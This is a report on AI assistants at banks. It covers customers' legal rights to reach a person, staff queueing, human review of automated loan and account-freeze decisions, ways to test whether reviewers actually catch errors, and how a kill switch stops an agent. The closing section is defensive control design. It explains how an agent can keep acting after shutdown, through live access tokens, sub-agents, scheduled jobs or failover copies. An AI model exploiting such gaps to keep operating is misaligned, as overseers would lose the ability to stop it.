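With 10% more requests, the mean wait triples. In the fifth row, staff lose one minute per customer because the transcript didn't arrive, and the mean wait rises from 81 seconds to about 19 minutes. The queue would take more than a working day to reach that long-run average, but waits would grow in the meantime. Fixing the transcript problem might cost less than hiring more staff.

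At 200 requests an hour the formula no longer applies, because there is enough work for 20 people and only 12 are available. They serve 120 customers an hour, so the queue grows by 80 every hour. Someone who joined at the end of the first hour would be behind about 80 others and would wait around 40 minutes. Shutting down the assistant would make the waits even longer, because it would redirect far more than 200 customers an hour to staff.

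Erlang C assumes that nobody gives up, that any member of staff can take any request, and that customers ask independently. Real customers do give up, which shortens the queue without helping them. The last assumption is the most doubtful for an AI system. If the assistant gives 50 customers the same wrong answer about a fee, many will ask for a person at about the same time, and the real wait will be longer than the formula predicts.

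### The European right to human intervention

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) gives some consumers a legal right to reach a person. It covers financial services contracts made at a distance, such as online or by phone. National governments had until 19 December 2025 to write it into their own law, and its rules have applied since 19 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* (2023).

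Article 16d requires firms to explain a contract well enough for customers to judge whether it suits them. As part of this duty, if a firm uses online tools, the consumer has a right "to request and to obtain human intervention" before the contract is concluded. The recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, list chatbots, robo-advice (automated financial advice) and interactive tools as examples. The help is free, but the firm has to provide it only during its business hours, so someone applying for an account at night can wait until morning or sign without talking to anyone. The help must be in the same language as the firm's pre-contract information.

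After the customer has signed, the right is weaker. It applies only "in justified cases" and, according to the recitals, without undue burden for the firm. The recitals suggest three such cases:

- the renewal of a contract;
- major difficulties for the customer;
- a need for further explanation of the terms.

For much of what the invented assistant does, customers have only the weaker right to a person. The directive's recitals treat opening a bank account as the initial agreement, and later deposits and withdrawals as operations under it. A customer opening an account through the assistant can insist on a person, but one whose payment has gone astray has already signed the agreement and would have to argue that the problem is a major difficulty. It surely can be, but the directive doesn't settle the question.

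The right also covers fewer products than its list of tools suggests. Under Article 16d(5), where another EU law on a particular financial service has its own rules about explanations, those rules apply instead. The recitals name the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance distribution, and the EU's consumer credit law has such rules as well. So the right probably doesn't cover a robo-adviser that recommends investments, even though the directive mentions robo-advice. The right matters most for products such as current and savings accounts that lack explanation rules of their own. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) reports that a European Commission review found EU consumers have no general right, across all sectors, to insist on a human.

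The EU directive puts the burden of proving compliance on the firm, which should encourage banks to log requests for a person and their outcomes. But it sets no maximum waiting time and doesn't specify how visible the option must be or what the person must be able to do. Hiding the option five screens deep might breach Article 16e, which bans manipulative design in general. The purpose of Article 16d is to help the customer understand the contract, so a person who could explain the contract but had no power to change anything would probably satisfy it.

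### Ireland's version

Ireland's finance minister, Simon Harris, signed the regulations on 30 June 2026, more than six months after the deadline for national laws. William Fry's *EU Distance Marketing Directive Transposed into Irish Law* describes them as fairly faithful to the directive, with the same right to a person before the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Ireland chose not to specify how firms should give explanations, though it could have. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) had reported that the government would not go beyond the minimum in several other areas. The Irish rules therefore also do not specify a waiting time.

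Breaking the new rules is an offence that the consumer protection authority or, where appropriate, the Central Bank of Ireland can prosecute, according to Matheson's *Ireland’s new distance financial services rules*. That gives an Irish bank a stronger reason to build a working handoff to a person than an Indian bank has under the Reserve Bank of India's "should" wording.

Law firms describe the scope of the regulations differently. William Fry and Matheson both list foreign exchange services and some short-term insurance policies as outside the regulations. McCann FitzGerald's *Click, Cancel, Comply* describes short-term policies, and contracts whose price moves with the market, as exceptions only to the customer's right to cancel. Matheson's passage on cancellation fits this narrower exception, so a currency service that sells through a chatbot should assume its customers can ask for a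 person.

It is also unclear whether the right to reach a person covers phone bots. The directive attaches the right to "online tools", which may not include a voice bot on an ordinary phone line, though that argument would look weak in court. In the Law Society Gazette's *Stronger protection comes in for financial-product purchases* (2026), Harris described the right broadly, as a way for customers to reach a human and not depend on automation alone. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) applies it to purchases online and by phone. The firm recommends clear paths from the chatbot to a live representative and training for the staff who take over.

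### Spain's three minutes

Spain went much further in its Law 10/2025 on customer service (BOE, 2025), which covers basic services such as energy and transport, and large companies in other sectors. Under Article 8, companies can't rely on automated answering alone. A chatbot must let customers ask for a person at any point in the conversation, and that person must answer in real time and identify themselves. A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor during the same contact. If the transfer would take three minutes or more, the company may get back to the customer later that working day. Companies must not cut customers off because of a long wait.

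The law also requires companies to ensure that 95% of requests for a person are "attended to, on average, in under three minutes" (in translation). This wording mixes two measures, the average wait and the share of customers who get through in time. The invented bank's average wait is 81 seconds, so it complies if the average must be below three minutes. It fails if 95% of customers must get through within three minutes, because 17% are still waiting at that point, and it would need 14 staff instead of 12 to comply.

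Spanish banks may be exempt from the three-minute limit, because their sector law takes precedence and the general law only fills its gaps. The amended sector law bans automated-only service and requires banks that offer phone or electronic service to provide a human operator. For phone calls, it requires only an answer as soon as possible within the technical and human means available, so a bank could blame a slow answer on a staff shortage. Management Solutions' *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela (LSAC)* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, argues that the general law still raises the standard for banks, especially for queries and service problems rather than formal complaints. On that reading, the three-minute limit could apply when a customer asks a bank's chatbot for a person, since the sector law sets no time for this. Both readings are arguable, and Spain's financial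 supervisors will have to decide.

Financial firms will soon have to give customers a route to a person. They have a twelve-month transition period, according to *Los servicios de atención al cliente de las entidades financieras* (Palá Laguna, 2026), and Management Solutions puts its end at 28 December 2026. Palá Laguna, a professor of commercial law, also points out that banks must provide round-the-clock service for complaints about interruptions to continuous services, but that the law doesn't identify those services. Payment services linked to basic accounts seem the most likely to qualify.

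### American laws and proposals

California will have the clearest deadline in the United States for connecting customers to a person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Right to Human Customer Service Act on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer a customer service chatbot to people in the state (Faisal, 2026, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*). A customer who asks for a person must get one within 15 minutes or a callback booked within one business day. The act's definition of a chatbot looks broad enough to cover a large bank's assistant, although a national bank might argue that federal banking law overrides the act.

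The callback makes this limit much weaker than it first appears. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, likewise describes a request that the company can schedule within one business day. A callback suits someone with a question about a mortgage statement, but it is close to useless for someone watching money leave their account.

New York City has proposed requiring businesses to offer a simple way to reach a human representative and to ensure that their automated systems give relevant and responsive help, according to *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026). The second requirement is unusual because it covers the quality of the bot as well as access to a person. The rules were still a proposal in November.

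Congress has done less. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025) on 29 July 2025, and the bill went to the Senate commerce committee the same day. It has not become law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 would require companies to disclose their use of AI in customer service and, on request, transfer the customer to a call centre in the United States, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The congress.wiki page on the bill describes the transfer as immediate. Much of the rest of the bill aims to keep jobs in the country, through measures such as a public list of employers that move call centres abroad and limits on their federal funding. Mitchell (2025), in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer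 Support*, reported warnings from industry analysts that the bill could create more problems than it solves. Combining access to a person with job protection is awkward, because a customer whose payment has gone missing needs someone with the authority to trace it, and where that person works matters much less.

*Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026), a consumer advocate's column, contrasts the states' progress with Washington's delay. Whether a rule sets a time limit makes a bigger difference to customers. The table applies each rule to the invented bank's 100 requests an hour.

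| Rule | Time limit for reaching a person | Status on 5 December 2026 | Staff needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU directive and Irish rules | None | In force | 11, the fewest that keep the queue from growing forever |
| California | 15 minutes, or a callback | Starts 1 January 2027 | 11, with callbacks for about 6% of requests |
| Spain, average wait | Under 3 minutes | Adaptation period for banks ends 28 December 2026; doubtful whether the figure applies to them | 12 |
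| Spain, 95 in 100 customers | Under 3 minutes | As above | 14 |
| US Senate bill | Immediate | Not passed | 19, for 99 in 100 customers to have no wait |

Giving nearly everybody an immediate transfer to a person would take almost twice as many staff as the workload requires, and most of the extra staff would be idle much of the time. Under Spain's stricter reading, the hypothetical bank would need two more people than it has now, which seems reasonable for a firm of its size.

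### What happened when companies relied on the bot

The CFPB's 2023 report is the best-known official study of bank chatbots, but it is now mostly out of date. It estimated that 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and found that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. Customers complained of wrong answers, circular conversations and trouble reaching a person. Their complaints show that these failures happen but not how often, because satisfied customers don't write to a regulator. Many of the chatbots followed fixed rules or matched keywords. Current assistants understand far more of what customers write, so fewer people should get stuck because the bot misread a sentence. That improvement doesn't help customers whose bank has hidden the option to reach a person or has no staff available.

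Commonwealth Bank of Australia made the staffing mistake in July 2025, when it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted that it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary. It let the affected workers choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave.

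The reduction of 2,000 calls a week that the bank cited could not by itself justify cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours, so the 2,000 calls would have to last about 51 minutes each to fill that time. The bank may have expected calls to keep falling, or had other reasons for choosing 45. A voice bot also tends to take the short calls first, such as balance enquiries, and leave the long ones for staff, so the number of calls can drop a good deal while the workload barely changes.

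Klarna, a Swedish payments and lending company, relied on AI more heavily and for longer. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under 2, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers were as satisfied as with human agents.

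Fifteen months later, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, in a small pilot of remote agents with flexible hours, and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. The retreat from AI that headlines described was limited. Klarna kept its assistant for most customers who didn't want a person, and in November 2025 it reported that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700, and had saved about $60 million.

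All of the Klarna figures come from the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public for much of this period and had reason to impress investors. It reported equal satisfaction scores in 2024 but admitted to lower quality in 2025. One plausible explanation is that the average hid the difficult cases. If 95 customers in 100 have a simple question and get a fast answer, the average score will look excellent even if the other five are served badly.

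### Why keeping customers away from staff is a poor measure

Call centres call the share of contacts that never reach staff the containment rate. It is popular because it is easy to calculate and closely tracks the savings. The invented bank's rate is 95%, because the assistant handles 1,900 of its 2,000 hourly conversations without passing them to staff.

Suppose the bank now moves the option to reach a person to the bottom of a second menu, and 40 of the 100 customers who want a person each hour give up with their problem unsolved. Only 60 requests get through, so containment rises to 97% and the queue almost disappears. A manager looking at those two measures would think the service had improved and might earn a bonus for it.

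Containment counts three kinds of customer together: those whose problem the assistant solved, those who gave up, and those who left satisfied with a wrong answer. To separate them, the bank could check how many customers come back about the same problem within a week through any channel, including phone and branch. Klarna's 25% fall in repeat enquiries was better evidence for its assistant than the headline two-thirds share of chats it handled. This check still misses customers who never discover the error, so the bank also needs staff to read a random sample of the conversations the assistant closed.

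For the handoff itself, useful measures would be:

- the share of people who asked for a person and actually reached one;
- the time from the first request to the first human reply, including any menus in between;
- the share of handoffs that the first member of staff could resolve without another transfer.

The second measure depends on when timing starts. Many systems start when the customer enters the queue, so they record a one-minute wait for a customer who spent six minutes getting the bot to transfer them and one minute in the queue.

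### Staff costs and customers' time

Companies have a fair case for making it somewhat harder to reach a person. Staff are expensive, and many customers ask for a person out of habit, though the assistant could often answer them faster. Each unnecessary request also delays someone who needs a person's help. If a bank put a large "talk to a person" button above every reply, the queue might become so long that the right to a person would mean little.

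Suppose each member of staff at the invented bank costs $30 an hour. Going from 12 staff to 14 costs an extra $60 an hour and cuts the mean wait from 81 seconds to 16. Across 100 customers, that saves about 1.8 hours of waiting, at about $33 per hour saved. The extra staff are hard to justify in an ordinary hour by saved time alone.

The two extra staff are more worthwhile in a busier hour. At 110 requests, they reduce the mean wait from 4 minutes 10 seconds to about 36 seconds and save 6.5 hours of customers' time, at a cost of roughly $9 per hour saved. They are mainly useful as insurance against a busy day or a fault in the assistant. The CFPB's report put the saving from a chatbot at about $0.70 per interaction compared with a human agent. At that rate, the 1,900 contained conversations save the bank $1,330 an hour, so it can afford two more staff, who would cost less than 5% of that.

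Average waiting time gives every minute equal weight, but a minute's delay matters little to someone with a question about a statement and can lose someone in the middle of a fraud their savings. A bank that can't hire should at least put urgent cases at the front of the queue, which needs no extra staff and makes everyone else wait only slightly longer if such cases are rare. Confident customers push through menus that make it hard to reach a person, while those who are elderly, distressed or unsure of the language are more likely to give up, even though they often need a person most. It is reasonable to ask once why a customer wants a person, but repeated attempts to talk them out of it mostly favour customers who are persistent.

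## Letting staff overrule an AI decision

A one-line policy can give bank staff the power to override an AI decision. Whether they use that power well depends on when they review the case, how much of it they can see, and how willing they are to disagree with the AI.

### Before, during or after the decision

A person can approve a decision before it takes effect, monitor the system while it runs, or review a decision after the customer complains. Banks tend to call all three human oversight, but each protects different people.

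Prior approval covers every customer if the approver really considers each case, but it costs the most. Someone who monitors the system may notice that refusals have doubled since Monday, but will probably miss one wrong refusal among hundreds of correct ones. A review after a complaint gives that one case close attention, but it starts after the harm has begun and does nothing for customers who don't complain.

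The timing also matters in law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision is automated unless a person is meaningfully involved before the firm applies it. That person must weigh the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the result. They must do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement.

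The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, with a person reviewing a decision only if the customer challenges it. The ICO treats these decisions as fully automated, so a bank can't use its complaints team as proof that people make its lending decisions.

### A refused loan

Suppose the invented bank also uses a model to decide loan applications. A customer, Elena, applies for a €6,000 loan in the app, and the model rejects it within seconds. She changed jobs recently, and the model missed one of her two salary payments, so it calculated her monthly income as €1,400 instead of €2,800. A credit agency also lists an old phone bill as unpaid, although she paid it.

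The reviewer needs to see the application, the data the model used and where each item came from, the score, the cut-off, and the factors that counted most against the applicant. A screen showing only "declined" and a score gives the reviewer no grounds to disagree. The bank could also have the reviewer record a provisional view of the file before seeing the model's answer. This takes longer, but makes it harder for the reviewer to agree out of habit.

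Elena can send a payslip, her new contract and the receipt for the phone bill. The EU's new consumer credit law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), limits what a lender may consider. Article 18 requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other finances. They may not use data from social networks or sensitive categories such as health. That can be awkward for a customer who wants to explain that illness caused missed payments. The bank should not use the diagnosis in its assessment, but it can consider evidence that the customer's income has recovered.

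The reviewer also needs the authority to approve the loan, within limits. The directive allows a lender to grant credit only if the customer is likely to repay as agreed, so the reviewer can't approve a loan out of sympathy alone. If the assessment turns out to be wrong, the lender can't cancel the loan or worsen its terms unless the customer knowingly withheld or falsified information. That is a fair reason to require a second signature on large loans. But if overturning a refusal takes two signatures and a written explanation, while confirming it takes one click, busy staff will confirm too many refusals.

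Changing the decision in the loan system is only part of the work, because other systems may have copied the refusal or the wrong income. The bank might have:

- a rule that automatically rejects anyone it refused in the past 30 days;
- an internal risk rating that now lowers the limit on Elena's credit card;
- a set of past decisions that it will use to train the next model.

The reviewer can't be expected to remember all of these, so it is better to give each decision a reference number, log every system that receives it, and send any correction to those systems. Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, similarly requires a firm that corrects personal data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the old data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This clearly covers Elena's income. It is less clear whether it covers a refusal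 that was based on accurate data and overturned only because the reviewer judged the case differently.

The bank can ignore the unpaid phone bill after seeing the receipt, but it can't correct the agency's records. The entry stays there until the agency or the phone company corrects it, so the next lender may refuse Elena for the same reason. The bank should at least tell her where the entry came from.

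Her case may also help other customers. If the model missed her salary because she changed jobs, it has probably made the same mistake with other customers, most of whom did not complain. If the reviewer records the reason for the override, the bank can use it to search for those customers.

### A frozen account

A frozen account needs a much faster review. Elena can wait a few days for a loan, but a customer with a frozen account may be unable to pay the rent or buy food. The ICO gives freezing an account for suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant enough for the legal safeguards to apply.

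Requiring staff to approve an account freeze in advance works poorly, because a thief could empty the account while the case waits. It is more sensible to let the AI freeze the account at once and have a person check soon afterwards, without waiting for a complaint. The customer can help by proving their identity and explaining the payment that raised suspicion. If the bank suspects money laundering, however, laws against tipping off suspects may restrict what staff can tell the customer.

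An override can be partial. A reviewer who is still unsure could release enough money for the rent and keep the rest frozen. Lifting the freeze must also unblock the customer's cards and restart standing orders. If the rent went unpaid during the freeze, someone still has to resend the payment, and the bank should probably cover the late fee.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

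For years, lenders and credit agencies could plausibly avoid this. The agency could say it only calculated a score and the lender made the decision, while the lender could say an employee had made the decision after looking at the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely closed this loophole in December 2023. A German bank had refused a loan to a person known in court as OQ after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When OQ asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets.

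The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the customer an explanation, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

The ruling does not specify how much a lender must rely on a score to be drawing "strongly" on it. In OQ's case, the Court understood that a low score led to refusal almost every time. A bank's override records may now be evidence of how much it relies on the score. If loan officers depart from the score in one case out of 500, the bank would struggle to argue that the score is merely one factor among many.

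In February 2025 the Court went further, ruling that customers can ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to their data. Giving them a mathematical formula would not be enough. The case concerned a customer who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check.

### The new right for borrowers

Directive 2023/2225 gives consumers who apply for credit a right that is easier to use than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automation, which gives firms a reason to add a nominal human reviewer. The directive applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer signs off on the decision. The customer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing.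 They can also give the lender their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the customer without delay and, if it used automated processing, say so and explain how to contest the result.

National governments had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225*. Χαλδούπης (2026), in *Ενισχυμένη προστασία καταναλωτών στα δάνεια*, reported from Greece four days later that the new framework had taken effect. Spain had not yet adapted its law in early October, when the European Commission gave it two months to do so, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026). Until a country writes the directive into national law, customers there generally can't enforce it against a private bank and have to rely on the GDPR.

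The directive sets no deadline for the review and does not specify how senior or independent the reviewer must be. A bank could ask a colleague of the original loan officer to look at the same information a month later. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, praises this part of the directive but doubts that its safeguards will do much for consumers. The rules are only two weeks old, so there are no results yet to show whether they help.

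### The UK's change and the EU's proposal

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. A British bank can now automate most loan decisions without fitting them into an exception, though tighter conditions remain for sensitive data.

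| Law | When it applies | What it gives the customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions based solely on automation, with significant effects | A ban with three exceptions; usually human intervention, a chance to respond and a right to contest |
| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | Any consumer credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to respond, and a review of the assessment and the decision |
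| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest |

The change would make little practical difference to Elena, since she could ask for a person to look at her case under any of these laws. It matters more before a bank builds its system, because a ban with exceptions requires the bank to justify automation in advance. The UK's approach depends much more on customers noticing and challenging bad decisions. It also depends on firms properly applying the test of meaningful involvement, and the ICO (2026) noted evidence of inconsistency on this in the impact assessment for its draft guidance.

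The EU may loosen Article 22 too, through the data protection part of the Digital Omnibus, which it has separated from the AI Act amendments it adopted in July. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission's proposal would no longer treat Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, moved back towards the existing text, and the Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition.

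EU governments want to widen the contract exception. The June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would remove an obvious argument against automated lending, that it isn't necessary because loan officers made these decisions for a long time. The governments agreed their position in October and next have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until they reach a deal, the present Article 22 applies.

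### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

All these laws are based on the assumption that a person who looks at an AI's output can improve on it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested part of this assumption in the summer of 2023, in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

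The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a proxy for job performance, and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy in the lending task from 91.7% to 84.5%.

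Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model, and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

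The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, and followed neither very much. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, participants chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

The AI still changed who got the loan or the job. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans when other characteristics were equal. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, participants favoured men instead of women.

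Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That describes the low rate of agreement well. But it shouldn't reassure a bank that plans to rely on human review to guard against a biased model, because the participants ignored much of the useful advice and still passed on the model's bias against women.

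The experiment is a less direct test of whether reviewers catch errors. Participants chose between two people with no default to accept, whereas someone reviewing Elena's refusal starts with the AI's decision and has to do extra work to disagree. A real reviewer may also see hundreds of cases a week, while participants saw only 12. Both differences would probably make automation bias worse in a bank than in the study, but the study can't show by how much.

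Follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants help explain the results. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Banks should also check the overrides themselves for bias. If staff overturn refusals for one nationality twice as often as for another with similar finances, the human review may be making lending less fair.

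### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Banks can easily count how often reviewers overrule the AI, but a low rate may mean either that the model is good or that reviewers accept whatever they see.

Let *e* be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct decisions that they overturn by mistake. Then

> override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

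The bank observes only the total. Here are two banks with the same override rate, assuming for simplicity that reviewers never overturn a correct decision:

| | Good model, alert reviewers | Poor model, passive reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 25 | 200 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 10% |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
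| Wrong refusals that remain | 5 | 180 |

A manager who sees only the 2% can't tell these banks apart, though one leaves 36 times as many customers with a wrong refusal.

Seeded test cases can separate alert reviewers from passive ones. The bank adds cases with known correct answers to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. Airport security does much the same by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. If the bank plants 50 wrong refusals, the alert reviewers should catch about 40 and the passive ones about 5. Allowing for chance, 40 out of 50 suggests a true rate between roughly 67% and 89%, and 5 out of 50 suggests a rate between roughly 4% and 21%. These ranges are far enough apart that even a small test can distinguish the two groups.

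The test also helps estimate how many real errors the model makes. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and correctly overturn 20 real refusals, the model probably made about 25 wrong refusals (20 ÷ 0.8). The same calculation gives 200 at the other bank, but the range is very wide, from about 95 to 460, because reviewers there caught only five planted errors. A bank with passive reviewers would need more test cases to measure its model's error rate, although it would already know that it has a problem.

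The bank should also plant some correct refusals. Otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

Good test cases are hard to make. An obvious error, such as an income of zero for someone with a salary, will make reviewers look more alert than they are. Old refusals that the bank later reversed are more realistic, but they come only from customers who complained. A wrong refusal is also hard to define, because the bank never learns whether someone it turned down would have repaid. The safest test cases therefore contain a mistake in the data or a misapplied rule, rather than depend on a close judgement about risk. The bank must also keep the results away from live systems, so a test refusal never reaches a real customer's credit record.

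### Checking each case or governing the process

Some regulators doubt that human review of individual outputs is worth defending. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers, that relying on a human in the loop for all the actions of AI agents is "unlikely to be realistic". Breeden thought more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed instead. The officials in Alexander's report wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process in which they use generative AI, as firms would have done before the technology arrived.

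The invented bank's figures support the argument that human review is hard to scale. If a person spent six minutes on each of the assistant's 200 hourly account actions, the bank would need 20 full-time reviewers, and customers would wait for every transfer. If its 12 current staff did nothing but review, they would have 3.6 minutes per action. Nearly all the payments they reviewed would be correct, and approving them repeatedly can lead to automation bias.

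Process controls can also find faults that individual review can't. Suppose a model refuses 30% of women and 20% of men with the same finances. Someone reviewing one woman's rejected application sees a low score and plausible reasons. Only someone who compares thousands of decisions can see the pattern. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, too, removing gender from the model worked better than warning people that it was biased.

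But a bank could pass every such audit and still have Elena's salary wrong. A statistical test of the whole portfolio wouldn't catch the error, because Elena has the payslip that shows it. The executive responsible for the process is accountable to the bank's board and its regulator, but Elena needs an answer about her own loan. The GDPR and the credit directive give her a right to that answer, so the bank can't withhold it on the grounds that the system is accurate on average.

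Reviewing a complaint also differs from checking an AI's output. A reviewer with Elena's payslip has information that the model lacked, and so a concrete reason to disagree. The Joint Research Centre's participants had only the data that the generic model had already used. Their results are a good argument against routine approval of every output, but a weaker one against reviews where the customer supplies new evidence.

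The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Breeden was discussing trading and payments, where agents may take many small actions, and did not propose abolishing the review of refused loans. Only a small share of actions also need a person's attention. Suppose 10 of the assistant's 200 hourly actions were serious enough to need a prompt check, such as blocking a customer's only card. At six minutes each, the checks would fill one person's hour. If two of those customers then contested the result and each review took half an hour, the reviews would fill a second person's hour. The bank would therefore need two people for this work, compared with 20 to approve every action.

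The European Banking Authority, which writes rules for the EU's banks, has been meeting national supervisors to make sure that bankers adequately oversee the processes they hand to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). Its concern extends to repetitive back-office tasks, and comes as bank executives promote AI as a way to employ fewer people. If a bank cuts the staff who review AI decisions along with those who did the routine work, its policy may still allow overrides when nobody has time to make them.

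## How a kill switch stops an AI system

People who review decisions one at a time can't keep up with an AI system that repeats the same error every few seconds. A kill switch acts on the whole system at once. It may be a single button on a screen, but it has to stop several pieces of software, some of which can keep running after the AI model has stopped.

### One press of the button

Suppose an update makes the invented bank's assistant send payments to the wrong accounts, and someone presses the button at 10:00. The app then sends new conversations to the fallback instead of the assistant. If this step fails, about 33 customers a minute keep arriving at a chat window that is faulty or silent.

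Rerouting doesn't affect conversations already under way. If they last three minutes on average, about 100 are open at any moment. The bank therefore also blocks calls to the model, which are the requests its software sends to get each reply or decision. Without the block, those customers keep talking to the faulty assistant, which can still make payments for them.

Even with the model cut off, the software around it may still carry out a decision the model made a moment earlier. So the bank revokes the agent's credentials, the digital keys, or tokens, that admit it to the payment and card systems. Many systems accept a key until it expires, without checking whether anyone has revoked it. If the block on the model had failed too, a key that lasts an hour could let through another 200 actions, and one that lasts five minutes about 17. The agent may also have passed keys to sub-agents, helper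 programs that do part of a task. *Stephen T independent response*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), says revocation should cover all of these keys, because "deactivating the agent while its tokens remain live is not deactivation".

Switching off an AI assistant may not stop the payments it has already scheduled. If a customer told it last week to pay the rent on the first of the month, ordinary scheduling software can send that payment without calling the model. If the bank overlooks these jobs, wrong payments may go out long after the assistant is switched off. Deleting the instructions would be nearly as bad, since most customers still want their rent paid. It is better to cancel the automatic run and keep the instruction, so that staff can check it before releasing the payment.

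Banks often run copies of a system in more than one region. If the stop reaches only one of two equal copies, the other continues to take 100 actions an hour. Automatic failover, which moves work elsewhere when a copy crashes, can make this worse because it may treat a deliberate stop as a crash and send all the traffic to the copy still running. To prevent this, the bank should store the stop order permanently and have every copy read it when it starts up. Otherwise a routine restart could turn the assistant back on.

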